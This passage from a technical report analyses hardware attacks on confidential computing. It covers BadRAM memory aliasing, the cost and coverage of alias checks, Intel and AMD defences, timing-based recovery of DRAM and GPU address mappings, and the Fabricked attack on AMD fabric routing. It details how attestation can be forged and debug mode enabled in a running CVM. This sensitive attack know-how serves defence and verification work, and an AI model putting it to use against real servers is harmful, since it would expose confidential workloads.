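The second step is necessary because a processor keeps copies of recently used data in its caches, labelled by physical address. It treats 10 GiB and 74 GiB as separate addresses, so writing to one does not update the cached copy of the other. If the check read that copy, it would find the correct tag and pass a module it should fail.

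Scrambling can also hide aliases from some checks. Memory controllers mix data with a pattern that depends on the physical address, and many also encrypt it, so the tag for 74 GiB is garbled when read through 10 GiB. The full check still works because the garbled tag also differs from the expected one. But a check that writes a tag to one address and looks for the same tag at another will miss the alias unless it first turns off the scrambling or cancels it out.

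The alias check overwrites memory, so it has to run before the memory holds anything useful. It also needs protection from the attackers it guards against, because if the board firmware ran the check, an attacker who controlled the firmware could skip it and report success. Wilke and co-workers conclude that the code needs something close to a small trusted execution environment of its own.

### The cost of checking 1 TiB

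A full check of 1 TiB of memory writes every byte and reads it back, moving about 2.2 trillion bytes. At an assumed 100 GB per second, this takes 22 seconds. If the start-up code used only one processor core and reached 10 GB per second, the check would take 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Checking a server with 4 TiB, roughly the maximum for a DGX B300, would take 88 seconds at the higher speed and nearly 15 minutes at the lower one. The servers in a cluster can all run the check at once, so checking 576 need not take longer than checking one.

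Wilke and colleagues consider a full scan impractical for machines with many or large modules. That may be right at the lower speed for a cloud company that restarts machines often. But an AI developer who starts a server once and then trains a model on it for weeks might find even a 15-minute scan acceptable.

They propose testing each address bit separately instead. The check picks two addresses that differ only in one bit, writes a random value to the first and reads the second. If the values match, the module is ignoring that bit. Addressing a 64-byte block in 1 TiB takes 34 bits, so the check needs only 34 writes and 34 reads. At 100 nanoseconds each, these would take about 7 microseconds, plus the time to clear the caches. The memory controller could also use this method to work out a module's size without relying on the SPD chip.

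A check that changes one physical address bit at a time can miss aliases whose addresses differ in several bits. On two of the group's Intel machines, the extra row bit corresponded to one bit of the physical address, so changing that bit would have revealed the alias. On the AMD machine, the memory was split into several regions, each with a different aliasing rule, so the same check starting from a single address could have missed some or all of the aliases.

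Another option is to run the full check on a random sample of pages. This finds an alias only if both of its pages are in the sample, so a 1% sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance (1% of 1%) of catching any given pair. If one of a server's sixteen 64 GiB modules reports 128 GiB, it creates about 16.8 million aliased pairs of pages, and a 1% sample would catch around 1,700 of them on average. A 0.01% sample would miss them all about 85% of the time.

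| Check of 1 TiB | Approximate time | Module that reports double its size | One aliased pair of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every address | 22 seconds | Found | Found |
| Random 1% of pages | 0.2 seconds | Almost certainly found | Found 1 time in 10,000 |
| One pair of addresses for each bit | Well under a millisecond | Found if the partners differ only in a tested bit | Almost always missed |

The times for the first two rows assume 100 GB per second, and scattered reads and writes could make the random sample slower. A false SPD record creates many aliases because each extra address bit doubles the module's apparent size, so a modest sample should find them. Aliasing only a few chosen pages would require a different method, such as added hardware, which could also start aliasing only after the check ended.

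### Intel's boot check and owner bit

Intel had designed its defences before BadRAM. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why the server version of SGX needed them. The original version used a tree of check codes to detect changes made through an alias, but reading the tree slowed programs down. Intel dropped the tree to cover larger memories, so it needed another defence against aliases. Attackers could create aliases, but so could complicated memory layouts and the use of spare memory to replace failing parts.

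SGX reserves a region of memory for protected programs. In what Intel calls *outside-in* aliasing, an address outside this region maps to a cell inside it, so the host's software can access that cell. In *inside-in* aliasing, two addresses within the region map to the same cell, so one protected program could access another's data.

An *owner bit* deals with outside-in aliases. Intel used one of the error-correction bits stored with each 64-byte block to record whether protected code last wrote to the block. Because the bit is stored with the data, it is the same whichever address the processor uses. The reverse map table lacks this property because it has a separate entry for each address.

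Suppose the 10 GiB address is inside the protected region and the 74 GiB address is outside. If the host reads from the 74 GiB address, the processor detects that protected code wrote the block and returns a fixed value instead of the encrypted data. If the host writes to the 74 GiB address, the write clears the owner bit. When the protected program next reads from the 10 GiB address, the processor treats the cleared bit as an attack and disables SGX. The processor checks the bit only after error correction, so a fault that the memory can repair does not disable SGX.

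The owner bit cannot detect inside-in aliases because both writes come from protected code. Johnson and colleagues write that no added hardware could detect these aliases while the machine runs. Trusted firmware therefore checks every location in the region at boot to confirm that writing to one does not overwrite another. On a server with two processors, the region can be as large as 1 TB. At 100 GB per second, writing it and reading it back would take 20 seconds.

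Starting with the fourth generation of Intel's Xeon Scalable processors, a separate program called the Alias Checking Trusted Module checks for aliases. It uses Intel's Trusted Execution Technology to run without trusting the board firmware. TDX can place a CVM anywhere in memory rather than only in a fixed region, so Wilke and co-workers believe the module has to check all of memory.

Their tests support this. On the Xeon 6330, they first made the protected region small enough that no two addresses inside it were aliases. SGX started, and reading protected memory through an alias returned only zeros. When they enlarged the region to include aliases, the server failed to boot and showed a general initialization error, which disappeared when they made the region small again. The Xeon 5515+ booted with altered modules, but neither TDX nor SGX started, even with only one such module installed.

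These results show that Intel's firmware catches a module that reports twice its real size, but not how, and the group found no public description of the method. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) says that firmware checks for aliases "across a set of known-good configurations" before it enables these protections, and makes sure the memory settings are locked. That wording could describe anything from a full scan of approved layouts to a few tests chosen for each one, so an outsider cannot calculate what the check would miss.

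Intel also says that some processor models store the owner bit in the error-correction data, while others, which have no room there, use a separate table in memory. If that table has an entry for each physical address, an alias could have its own entry, and the boot check would matter much more.

TDX does not start if the check fails, so a customer who receives a valid TDX report can infer that the machine passed. This applies to the DGX B300, which has Intel host processors, if its operator uses TDX.

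### AMD's fix

AMD considers invasive physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protection. It decided to fix BadRAM anyway because the attack was cheap and the repair fairly easy, according to the statement that Wilke reproduces. During boot, firmware on AMD's security processor now tests how the memory responds to address bits, and acts if the results do not match the SPD record. This sounds more like the test of individual bits than a full scan, but AMD's statement does not give the algorithm.

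AMD published the fix on December 10, 2024, as bulletin AMD-SB-3015. It rated the flaw as medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10. A protected machine needs at least these versions of two pieces of firmware:

| Processors | Platform Initialization firmware | SEV firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Third-generation EPYC (Milan, Milan-X) | Milan PI 1.0.0.D | 1.55.22 |
| Fourth-generation EPYC (Genoa, Genoa-X, Bergamo, Siena) | Genoa PI 1.0.0.D | 1.55.38 |

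AMD sends the firmware to server makers, who build it into updates for their own boards. Supermicro, for example, included the fix in version 3.0 of its firmware for Milan boards and version 3.1 for Genoa boards. Operators then have to install the update and restart the machine, so a customer cannot assume that every rented AMD machine has the fix.

For this reason, AMD added a bit called ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE to the attestation report. According to AMD, a value of 1 means that a check for aliased addresses has finished since the last system reset and found none. The bit returns to 0 at every reset. The host can read the same information from the platform's status, but a remote customer should use the signed report.

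If the alias-check bit is 0, the firmware may be too old to run the check, the check may not have finished, or it may have found an alias. A verifier cannot tell which from the bit alone, so the safe policy is to reject any machine that reports a 0.

A value of 1 in this bit records the result of a past check, which may have run long before the report was signed. The bit also doesn't show how many addresses the firmware tested. Someone who adds hardware after the check can create aliases while the bit remains 1. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a later notice about an attack that requires access to the motherboard, says the company plans no fix because the attack is outside its threat model.

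The bit is useful only if the verifier checks it. The bulletin cites AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) for the report's layout. Software that checks reports has begun to cover the bit, and Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the documentation for one such product, lists it. A verifier that checks only the signature and the launch digest could still accept an unpatched machine, on which BadRAM can forge that digest.

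### Arm's requirements

Arm designs processors that other companies build into their chips. Its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects whole virtual machines, as SEV-SNP and TDX do. The CCA security model includes requirements for protecting memory outside the chip.

Wilke and co-workers studied Arm's documents because they had no CCA hardware to test. Arm recommends encryption methods that do not detect when data has been altered or replaced with an older copy. It requires the most privileged firmware's data to be kept either inside the chip or in outside memory that is checked for alterations. The exception is the Granule Protection Table, which holds the access rules for memory and is stored entirely outside the chip. This table serves much the same purpose as AMD's reverse map table, so an alias to it could be just as damaging.

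According to the paper, CCA could be vulnerable to BadRAM unless the machine checks for aliases. The group's website adds that Arm's specification appears to require such checks. Companies that build CCA chips would still have to implement them, and a customer would need evidence from the particular chip that its check had run and passed.

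## What a memory check must know about undocumented address mappings

A check that flips one address bit at a time can miss an alias, and might have missed one on the AMD machine in the BadRAM experiments. Choosing better test addresses requires some knowledge of the address mapping, the rule a memory controller uses to turn a physical address into a channel, bank, row and column. Processor makers publish little about this rule for current chips, so outsiders who want to write or audit an alias check have to work out how much of the mapping they need and how to get it.

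### How a memory controller spreads addresses

A server processor has several memory channels that can transfer data at the same time. Each channel connects to one or more modules. Within a module, each bank can have only one row open at a time, held in a circuit called the row buffer. Reading from the open row is fast. To read from another row of the same bank, the controller must close the open row and open the new one, which takes longer.

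The controller spreads neighbouring addresses over many channels and banks so that a program working through a large array doesn't keep one bank busy while the others are idle. It usually does this with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each bit of the bank number, for example, is the XOR of a few bits of the physical address.

The same address bit can have several uses, and this overlap defeats simple alias checks. Wi, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Sudoku* that recent Intel desktop processors use most of the address bits in their address-mapping functions, including bits that also select the row.

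### The mapping as a matrix

Every output bit is an XOR of address bits, so a matrix A of 0s and 1s can describe the whole mapping. Each row of A represents one output bit and has a 1 in the column for every address bit that contributes to it. Multiplying A by an address p, with XOR in place of addition, gives the location Ap.

Two addresses p1 and p2 reach the same location when Ap1 = Ap2, which is the same as

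A(p1 XOR p2) = 0

Whether two addresses share a memory cell depends only on their difference. The differences that A turns into zero form its *null space*, which always contains the zero vector because every address differs from itself by zero. In an honest mapping, the null space contains nothing else. If it also contains another vector d, every address p shares a memory cell with p XOR d.

Take a memory with 16 addresses of four bits each, p3 p2 p1 p0, and this mapping:

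| Output | p3 | p2 | p1 | p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank = p0 XOR p3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Column = p1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row, high bit = p3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row, low bit = p2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a difference d3 d2 d1 d0 leaves all four outputs unchanged. The row bits require d3 = 0 and d2 = 0, and the column bit requires d1 = 0. The bank bit requires d0 = d3, so d0 is also 0. The null space therefore contains only 0000, so the 16 addresses map to 16 different cells.

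If the module has half as many rows as its SPD record lists and ignores the high row bit, the third line of the matrix no longer has any effect. The other lines still require d2 = 0 and d1 = 0, but d3 and d0 only have to be equal, so they can both be 1. The null space now contains 1001, so the alias of any address is that address XOR 1001.

| Address | Bank | Column | Row the controller sends | Row the module uses |
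|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | 0 | 1 | 00 | 0 |
| 1011 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The addresses 0010 and 1011 reach the same cell but differ in two bits, so a check that flips only one bit of an address would miss the overlap. Flipping the top bit of 0010, for example, gives 1010, which is in another bank. The check would pass a module that has only half the memory it reports.

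### How much a check needs to know

The full tag-and-read-back pass does not depend on the mapping, so an outsider who can write to all of memory and wait for the pass to finish does not need to know the vendor's undocumented mapping. In the example, the pass would write 16 tags to eight cells and lose eight of them, whichever addresses shared a cell.

Knowing A allows a faster check. For each output bit, the checker can calculate the address difference that changes only that bit. In the example, the difference for the high row bit is 1001. Testing one pair of addresses with the calculated difference for each output bit will reveal any single bit that a module ignores.

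An outsider without the mapping can try many more differences. On a server that reports 1 TiB, an address has 34 bits above the 64-byte block, so 52,955 differences have one to four bits set. One of these would be the equivalent of 1001. The check can still fail if the missing row bit also affects so many bank and channel functions that cancelling its effects requires flipping more than three other bits.

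If the column bits and the functions for channels, ranks and banks are known but the row functions are not, the checker can still test every difference that changes only the row. A module that reports 17 row bits has 2^17 − 1, or 131,071, such differences.

Each targeted check must start from at least one address in every module, because an altered module aliases only its own addresses. With 16 modules, a checker who knows the mapping needs 16 starting addresses. Without the mapping, 200 random starting addresses would miss a particular module only about twice in a million attempts.

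| What the checker knows | Differences tested | Starting addresses | Time | Result for an ignored row bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and flips single bits | 34 | 200 | 1.4 milliseconds | Missed if the bit also selects a bank |
| Nothing, and flips up to four bits | 52,955 | 200 | 2.1 seconds | Probably found |
| Everything except the row functions | 131,071 | 16 | 0.4 seconds | Found |
| The full mapping | 34 | 16 | 0.1 milliseconds | Found |

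These times assume that each write and each read takes 100 nanoseconds, and they leave out the time to clear the caches. Even the slowest of these checks takes a tenth as long as the 22-second full pass. An outsider can therefore still run the check when a secret mapping uses only XOR functions, though it takes somewhat longer and the result is somewhat less certain than if the mapping were known.

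### Layouts that need more than XOR

These shortcuts work because one difference applies to every address, but that is not true of all machines. *Knock-Knock* (Plin, Casalino and colleagues, 2025) describes work by others on AMD processors, where XOR functions that fitted one area of memory failed in another. The functions worked only after the researchers corrected each address by a constant offset. Wi and colleagues call this a PCI offset. PCI connects plug-in devices, which take up part of the physical address range.

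A small offset can break the rule in the four-bit example. If the controller subtracts 1 from each address before applying the matrix, 0010 shares a cell with 1001, and 0011 shares one with 1100. The first pair differs by 1011 and the second by 1111. An offset like this may explain why the AMD machine in the BadRAM experiments had several regions with different aliasing rules. A checker can undo the offset if it is known, or otherwise repeat the tests from many more starting addresses.

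The number of possible results from a set of XOR functions is also always a power of two. Seven functions give 128 results, so hardware with 96 destinations needs an extra step. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a step in NVIDIA's H20, a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The H20's shared cache has 96 slices, each handling part of the GPU's memory.

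The group tested every ordered pair among 1,024 addresses, using the fact that two operations in the same slice delay each other. Of 1,048,576 pairs, 12,288 collided. An even spread would imply 85.3 slices, which is impossible. But if 64 slices receive one of the 128 results each and 32 slices receive two, the chance of a collision is

64 × (1/128)² + 32 × (2/128)² = 3/256

which gives exactly 12,288. The slices that receive a double share change every 128 KiB, so that over 384 KiB they all receive the same amount. A checker who knew only the seven XOR functions would get the destination of many addresses wrong.

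Memory that the checker cannot reach is a more serious problem because it affects the full pass too. Suppose the firmware in the four-bit example reserves every address that starts with 1. The checker can write tags only to 0000 through 0111, which all have separate cells, so every tag survives. But anyone who can write to the reserved addresses can change all the data at the other addresses.

Firmware and security processors reserve some of a machine's memory for themselves. A check can test all of the memory if it runs before they reserve their share, but only the processor or board maker can install a check that early. A customer or outside auditor usually runs a check after the operating system has started, so they would need an accurate list of the reserved ranges to know what it had not tested.

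### Recovering the mapping by timing

An outsider can recover much of the mapping by measuring how long memory takes to respond. According to Plin and colleagues, the first generic method was *DRAMA*, which Pessl, Gruss and others published in 2016. It repeatedly alternates reads between two addresses. The reads are slow if the addresses are in different rows of the same bank and fast otherwise, because the controller has to close one row before it can open another in the same bank.

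DRAMA uses the slow pairs to group addresses by bank, and then tries possible XOR functions until it finds the ones that fit these groups. The number of possible functions doubles with every extra address bit. On machines with 16 GB of memory, the search took several hours.

Plin and colleagues replaced the search with algebra. If two addresses are in the same bank, every bank function gives the same result for both, and so gives 0 for their difference. Each slow pair therefore gives one equation that all the bank functions must satisfy. In the four-bit example, timing might produce slow pairs with the differences 0100, 1001 and 1011. The first shows that the bank function does not use p2. The second shows that it uses either both p3 and p0 or neither, and the third then rules out p1. The only function left is p0 XOR p3, which is correct.

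This calculation also finds a null space, but of a matrix made from measured differences. It yields the lines of A, whereas the alias check starts from A and looks for addresses that collide. (The answer is 1001 in both cases only because the example is so small.)

The method needs only 584 random pairs for a 99% chance of success on a machine with 4 GB of memory and four bank and channel functions, even if 5% of the pairs classified as slow are wrong. To cope with such errors, the program solves for the functions using several smaller samples and keeps those found in most of them.

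Plin and colleagues recovered mappings on ten platforms with between 1 GB and 512 GB of memory. Recovering the mapping for the largest, the host side of an early NVIDIA AI server called the DGX-1, took a few minutes. The recovered functions predicted which new address pairs would be slow with more than 99% precision and recall. Two of the ten mappings could be compared with published ones, and both matched.

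The method failed on a Raspberry Pi 4 and an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, where all address pairs took about the same time to access. The group concluded that the memory controllers on these boards close the row after every access, which removes the timing difference between fast and slow pairs.

### What the recovered functions leave open

Timing shows whether two addresses share a bank or a row, but different sets of functions can fit the same timings. In the four-bit example, the true row functions are p3 and p2, but p3 and p3 XOR p2 would group the addresses into the same rows. Plin and colleagues choose between such sets by assuming that hardware designers use as few logic gates as possible and that each row function has an address bit of its own. They consider this realistic but acknowledge that if it is wrong, the row functions may be wrong too.

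This ambiguity can make an alias check fail. A checker who believed the second set would test the differences 1101 and 0100, one for each supposed row bit, and would miss the alias at 1001. Testing every difference that changes only the row avoids the mistake, because it doesn't require knowing the individual row functions.

The method also cannot distinguish the controller's mapping from any rearrangement inside the memory chips, because it treats everything between the processor and the memory cells as one black box. It needs administrator rights to translate a program's virtual addresses into physical ones. If devices of the same model share a mapping, as Plin and colleagues observed, it needs those rights only once per model.

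A recovered mapping does not by itself reveal a module that misreports its size. The controller causes the delay by opening and closing rows according to the size the module reports, so two aliased addresses should look like addresses in two ordinary rows. The checker still has to write data and see whether it gets overwritten.

Wi and colleagues' tool goes further by sorting the functions that an earlier program has found into those for channels, ranks, bank groups and banks. It uses two more timing effects. The first is that memory pauses briefly at regular intervals to refresh its cells, and addresses that share a refresh schedule pause together. The second is that the delay between two consecutive reads depends on whether they go to the same bank group, rank or module.

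The tool also identifies the row and column bits and tests whether the complete mapping gives every address its own location. For each independent part of the mapping, it compares the number of independent functions with the number of address bits they use. If there are fewer functions than bits, two addresses would map to the same location, so a function must be missing. This test uses the null-space condition to find errors in the recovered mapping rather than in the memory.

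Some labels remain uncertain. The tool cannot distinguish ranks from modules if a machine uses the same delay for both. When several answers fit, it follows the usual convention that high address bits select rows and low bits select columns.

Wi and colleagues tested three Intel desktops and one AMD desktop, with one or two memory channels and one or two modules per channel. On every machine, changing the number of channels or modules changed some of the mapping functions. A published mapping for a server would therefore have to cover each memory configuration that its maker supports. However, two Intel processors from different generations had identical mappings with DDR5 memory.

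### Testing a recovered mapping

Most of these tools report one answer and offer little evidence that it is complete. Zhang and Harris (2026) address this basic weakness in *Verified DRAM Address Mapping Reverse Engineering with Threshold Sweep*. Their program repeats the algebra with many different cut-offs between fast and slow memory accesses, then checks each resulting set of functions using tests from a 2025 paper by Heckel and colleagues.

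The *group test* sorts 20,000 addresses into the banks that the functions predict. It then pairs one address with another from the same predicted bank, and with one from a different predicted bank. The functions pass if the same-bank pair is slow and the different-bank pair is fast. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, the different cut-offs produced five candidate sets of functions. The best set, which had seven functions, passed 99.7% of the time.

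The *single-function test* removes one function and repeats the group test. Without that function, each predicted bank combines two real ones, so about half the partners predicted to share a bank do not. The pass rate should therefore fall by half, and it did for each of the seven functions. If removing a function made no difference, that function would be redundant or wrong.

These tests help an auditor by measuring the error rate of a plausible mapping. So far they cover only bank functions on two small boards. The second was a Raspberry Pi 4B, a computer on which Plin and colleagues found no usable signal, so timing can work on at least some versions of it. The tests rely on the same timing differences as the recovery, so they could miss anything that distorts both in the same way.

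Timing recovery is still regularly used outside security research. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time System* (2026) describes a version of DRAMA for Arm processors that repeats each measurement many times to make up for a coarser clock.

Removing precise clocks from a machine would not keep its address mapping secret. *HOMARD* (Quéré, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) recovered mappings from power readings that three Arm boards make available to ordinary programs. This works because different kinds of memory access use different amounts of power, even when they take the same time.

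### GPU memory

GPUs are harder to study because NVIDIA does not normally expose physical GPU memory addresses to software. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) worked around this on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. It reserved a single 47 GB array and used positions in the array in place of physical addresses. It then timed accesses to pairs of positions, as DRAMA does, and built a lookup table of which positions share a row.

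Because the chip is large, some memory is farther from the processor cores, and reading one distant address could take as long as reading a slow pair nearby. The researchers therefore compared only addresses with similar delays when read alone. They found that each bank has about 64,000 rows of 2 KB, and that consecutive 256-byte pieces of the array go to different banks. The table stayed valid after restarts because large arrays kept the same layout.

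Mapping one bank took four hours. The GPU has 384 banks, so mapping them one after another would take 64 days. Lin and colleagues needed only four banks for their *Rowhammer* attack, which opens certain rows so often that bits flip in the rows next to them. They produced eight flips across the four banks, although the mapping was secret.

Later work has filled in other parts of the picture:

| Study | Hardware | What it found | Effort |
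|---|---|---|---|
| *SGDRC* (2024) | Several NVIDIA models | Which channel serves each 1 KiB of memory | A month of sampling for each model |
| Fan and colleagues (2026) | H100, H200, B200 | Which half of the GPU's memory system serves each address | About 10 seconds |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | H20, H100, A800, RTX 4090 | Which cache slice serves each address within a 2 MiB page | Automated, with no time given |

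*SGDRC* (2024) reports that the channel functions of many NVIDIA GPUs are not purely XOR, so it uses a neural network trained on 15,000 measurements to imitate the function. The network labelled over 99.9% of new addresses correctly. That is accurate enough for improving performance, but an alias check could not treat the result as exact, because an error rate of even 0.1% would mislabel about 50,000 pieces of memory on a 48 GB card.

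*Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler function that uses only XOR. Large NVIDIA GPUs have two halves, and a processor core reads faster from its own half. This function chooses the half from 16 address bits on the H200 and B200 and 14 on one version of the H100. On all three GPUs, the chosen half can change at every 4 KB. Checking the function against 80 GB of memory took about 15 minutes.

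Wang and colleagues found the same 4 KB step on the H20. Their published functions cover only the lowest 21 address bits, because with 2 MiB pages a program's virtual addresses match the physical ones only in those bits. None of these studies gives the complete bank and row functions for an H100 or any newer GPU.

A GPU's memory layout can also change during its life. When the A6000 and similar models detect an uncorrectable error, they retire the affected row and use a spare after the next reset (Lin, Qu and colleagues, *GPUThor*, 2026). Two GPUs of the same model may therefore have different layouts after repairs, and no check can test a spare row until the GPU puts it into use.

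A full tag pass avoids most of these unknowns on a GPU, just as it does on a CPU. At an assumed 1 TB per second, writing and reading back 288 GB would take about 0.6 seconds. It is harder to establish which addresses the pass can reach. The A6000 array left out 1 GB, and GPUs keep their page tables, the records that translate virtual addresses into physical ones, in their own memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) located these tables by modifying NVIDIA's open-source driver to print their locations. Someone who controls the driver can therefore learn some of the physical layout, and an auditor could use the same approach to list some of the memory that a pass had missed.

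### Secrecy and disclosure

Vendors have said little publicly about why they keep these mappings private. Fan and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, write that the company hides such details to make its GPUs simpler to program. It is reasonable to spare programs from dealing with the mapping, since software that depended on one layout might run badly on the next model, but that is not a reason to keep auditors from reading it.

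Security may be another reason the mappings are undocumented. A Rowhammer attacker has to know which addresses are in neighbouring rows, and publishing the mapping would save some work. It would save little for host memory, where recovering the mapping takes minutes and an attacker can practise on a machine of the same model. It would save more for GPUs, where recovery still takes hours or weeks.

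Secrecy also hinders verifiers more than attackers. An attacker can succeed with an accurate map of a few banks, as the GPUHammer experiment showed, but a verifier has to rule out aliases everywhere and so needs a complete and correct mapping for the exact configuration being checked. Plin and colleagues similarly point out that Rowhammer defences cannot protect the right rows unless the defender knows where they are.

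Processor makers have disclosed some of these mappings before. AMD published the functions for some older processors in its guides for firmware developers. According to Wi and colleagues, some Intel processors still expose parts of the mapping through their settings, and Linux uses this information on servers to identify which memory component caused an error.

A vendor that did not want to publish the full mapping could give it to verifiers under a confidentiality agreement. To be useful for alias checks, the disclosure would have to include the XOR functions, any offsets, the rules for layouts that are not powers of two, the reserved address ranges, and a list of the memory configurations it covers.

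A verifier that knew the mapping could also judge the alias checks that AMD and Intel run at boot, if the companies disclosed which addresses those checks compare. It could then calculate which address differences each check covers. If the equivalent of 1001 were not among them, a module could report twice its real size and still pass.

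## How security processors check the routing set by untrusted firmware

A write to protected memory can go to the wrong place even when a server's memory modules are sound and its address mapping is correct. Before a request reaches a memory controller, routing tables inside the processor determine whether it goes to memory or to a device. Board firmware, which neither AMD nor Intel asks customers to trust, fills in some of these tables, so something else has to check them.

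An alias check cannot replace the routing check because it tests only the path to memory from the component that runs it. In the Fabricked attack, the main cores reached the right memory while the security processor's writes to the same addresses disappeared.

### Routes inside a multi-chip processor

Manufacturers now build server processors from several small pieces of silicon, since large pieces have more defects. AMD connects the pieces with its Infinity Fabric, whose data fabric carries requests between the main cores, the memory controllers and the devices.

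Devices and memory share one range of physical addresses. Software operates a USB controller, for example, by reading and writing the addresses where its settings are, a method called memory-mapped I/O. The data fabric therefore needs routes to both memory and devices. According to Schlüter and colleagues, it has 20 memory routes and 16 device routes, each with a first address, a last address and a destination.

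The security processor sets the memory routes before it starts the main cores. Researchers tried to overwrite these routes during start-up and again from the operating system, and failed every time. The board firmware sets the device routes, because they depend on the board's layout and on which devices are plugged into it.

A device route may overlap a memory route. The overlap does not harm the main cores, because they label each request as meant for memory or for a device. But requests that enter the fabric from the device side follow the device routes first, and the security processor turned out to be on that side.

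Suppose a memory route covers everything up to 64 GiB, and someone adds a device route that covers the address 10 GiB and leads nowhere:

| Who sends a request to 10 GiB | Route the fabric uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A main core reading memory | Memory | The core gets the right data |
| The unit that checks a network card's access rights | Device | It reads all ones and refuses access |
| The security processor writing to memory | Device | The fabric discards the write |

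The second case fails safely because all ones happens to mean "prohibited". The third case does not fail safely, because the security processor continues as if its write had succeeded.

This priority surprised Schlüter and colleagues because AMD's published source code labels the security processor's requests as meant for memory. They should therefore follow the memory routes, as the cores' requests do. The researchers could not tell whether the hardware has a bug, the comments in the code are misleading, or the label gets lost on the way.

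### The table that records who owns each page

The security processor's most important writes create the reverse map table, which holds SEV-SNP's access rules. Slides from a talk at the Black Hat security conference give some sample rows, simplified here:

| Physical page | May the hypervisor write to it? | Guest that owns it | Guest's address for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x0000 | No | 5 | 0x4000 |
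| 0x1000 | Yes | None | None |
| 0x3000 | No | 7 | 0xFA000 |

The second column keeps the hypervisor from overwriting a CVM. The last column keeps it from swapping two of the guest's pages. The hypervisor chooses which physical page each guest address leads to, so without this check it could swap pages without decrypting them. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, give the example of a guest with one function that checks a password and another that always returns 0, the value for success. On AMD's earlier design, swapping the pages containing these functions let anyone log in. With the table, the processor detects that the page belongs at a different guest address and blocks the access.

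Each 4 KiB page needs a 16-byte entry, so the table takes up about 0.4% of the memory it covers. Covering 1 TiB takes a 4 GiB table, which is too large to keep inside the chip, so AMD stores the table in ordinary memory and uses the table's own entries to protect it.

The entries that protect a 4 GiB table take up 16 MiB of it. The entries for those 16 MiB take up 64 KiB, and the entries for those 64 KiB take up 256 bytes. These 256 bytes normally fit on one page, and the entry that protects this page is on the page itself. The whole table's protection thus depends on one entry (or two, if the bytes cross a page boundary), and someone who can change it can then change all the others.

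Such a table can protect itself only once it has the right contents. It is empty at power-on, so the security processor must fill it while another mechanism keeps the hypervisor out. Fabricked and RMPocalypse both exploit this short period.

### The missing lock check

Before it enables SEV-SNP, AMD's security processor requires every main core to be in its normal mode, with no virtual machine running. The registers that tell each core which addresses belong to memory must be locked and agree across all cores. The security processor also builds its own map of memory and devices, confirms that the space set aside for the reverse map table is in memory, and rejects any overlap with a device route.

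Near the end of start-up, the board firmware is supposed to request that the security processor lock the fabric's routes. Schlüter and colleagues removed this request from the firmware, and SEV-SNP still started. The security processor required the registers in the cores to be locked but never checked the lock on the fabric.

An adversary who controls the board firmware and the hypervisor could therefore pass the overlap check and change a device route afterwards. The security processor's writes to the table had no effect, but the processor still reported that SEV-SNP had started correctly. The table kept the hypervisor's contents, including permission for the hypervisor to edit it.

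AMD's firmware relied on two assumptions: that the map it had checked would stay accurate, and that a request labelled as memory would go to memory. Both were false. If either had been true, this version of the attack would have failed.

A root-of-trust chip on the board, often used to meet NIST's resiliency guidelines, may reject the changed firmware, but SEV-SNP does not interact with that chip. The chip also does not protect against the board's maker, and some cloud companies design their own boards.

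### What Fabricked achieved on a Zen 5 server

The test machine had a 16-core AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) on an ASRock server board and ran version 1.55.44 of the SEV firmware. The group had no suitable board for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and chose not to test rented cloud machines because faulty firmware could have left someone else's server unable to start.

With control of the table, the researchers replayed an approved CVM's launch digest, as in the BadRAM attack. The forged attestation succeeded every time.

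They also turned on debug mode in a running CVM. If a customer permits debugging when a CVM starts, the hypervisor may request that the security processor decrypt the CVM's memory. The permission is one bit in the security processor's encrypted record of that CVM. Only the reverse map table protects the record from changes. An attacker can't choose the bit's value because of the encryption, but changing the encrypted data makes it decrypt to random values, so each try has a 50% chance of setting the bit.

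At those odds, success should take two tries on average. Over 1,006 runs, the whole attack took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds. The longest run took 21 tries. If every try were an independent coin toss, a run that long would occur in only about one in a thousand experiments of this size, so the tries may not have been quite independent. This makes little practical difference, since the CVM cannot detect failed tries.

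The customer's attestation report does not reveal the change, because the CVM obtained the report before the bit changed. Requesting another report would not help much, because the request passes through the hypervisor, which could restore the original record before forwarding the request.

Computing a check code over the whole record with a secret key would have exposed both attacks, because each changed only part of the record. An adversary could still restore a complete old record, so the security processor would also need to check that the record is current.

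### Two repairs, and why the order matters

Schlüter and colleagues propose two repairs. The first is a firmware change that would have the security processor confirm that the fabric's routes are locked, or lock them itself, and then rebuild its map before starting SEV-SNP. The second is to make the fabric send the security processor's memory requests to memory, whatever the device routes contain. This second repair might take a small correction or a new generation of processors, and only AMD has the design information to tell which.

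Security processors need to rebuild the map as well as confirm the lock, because the board firmware could add a bad route and then request the lock as usual, which would keep the route in place until the next restart. They also need to read the routes after the lock is set, since a route could change between an earlier read and the lock.

| Security processor's steps | Bad route added before the first step | Bad route added between the steps | Bad route added after the last step |
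|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Found | Not applicable | Missed |
| Lock only | Missed | Not applicable | Blocked |
| Read, then lock | Found | Missed | Blocked |
| Lock, then read | Found | Blocked | Blocked |

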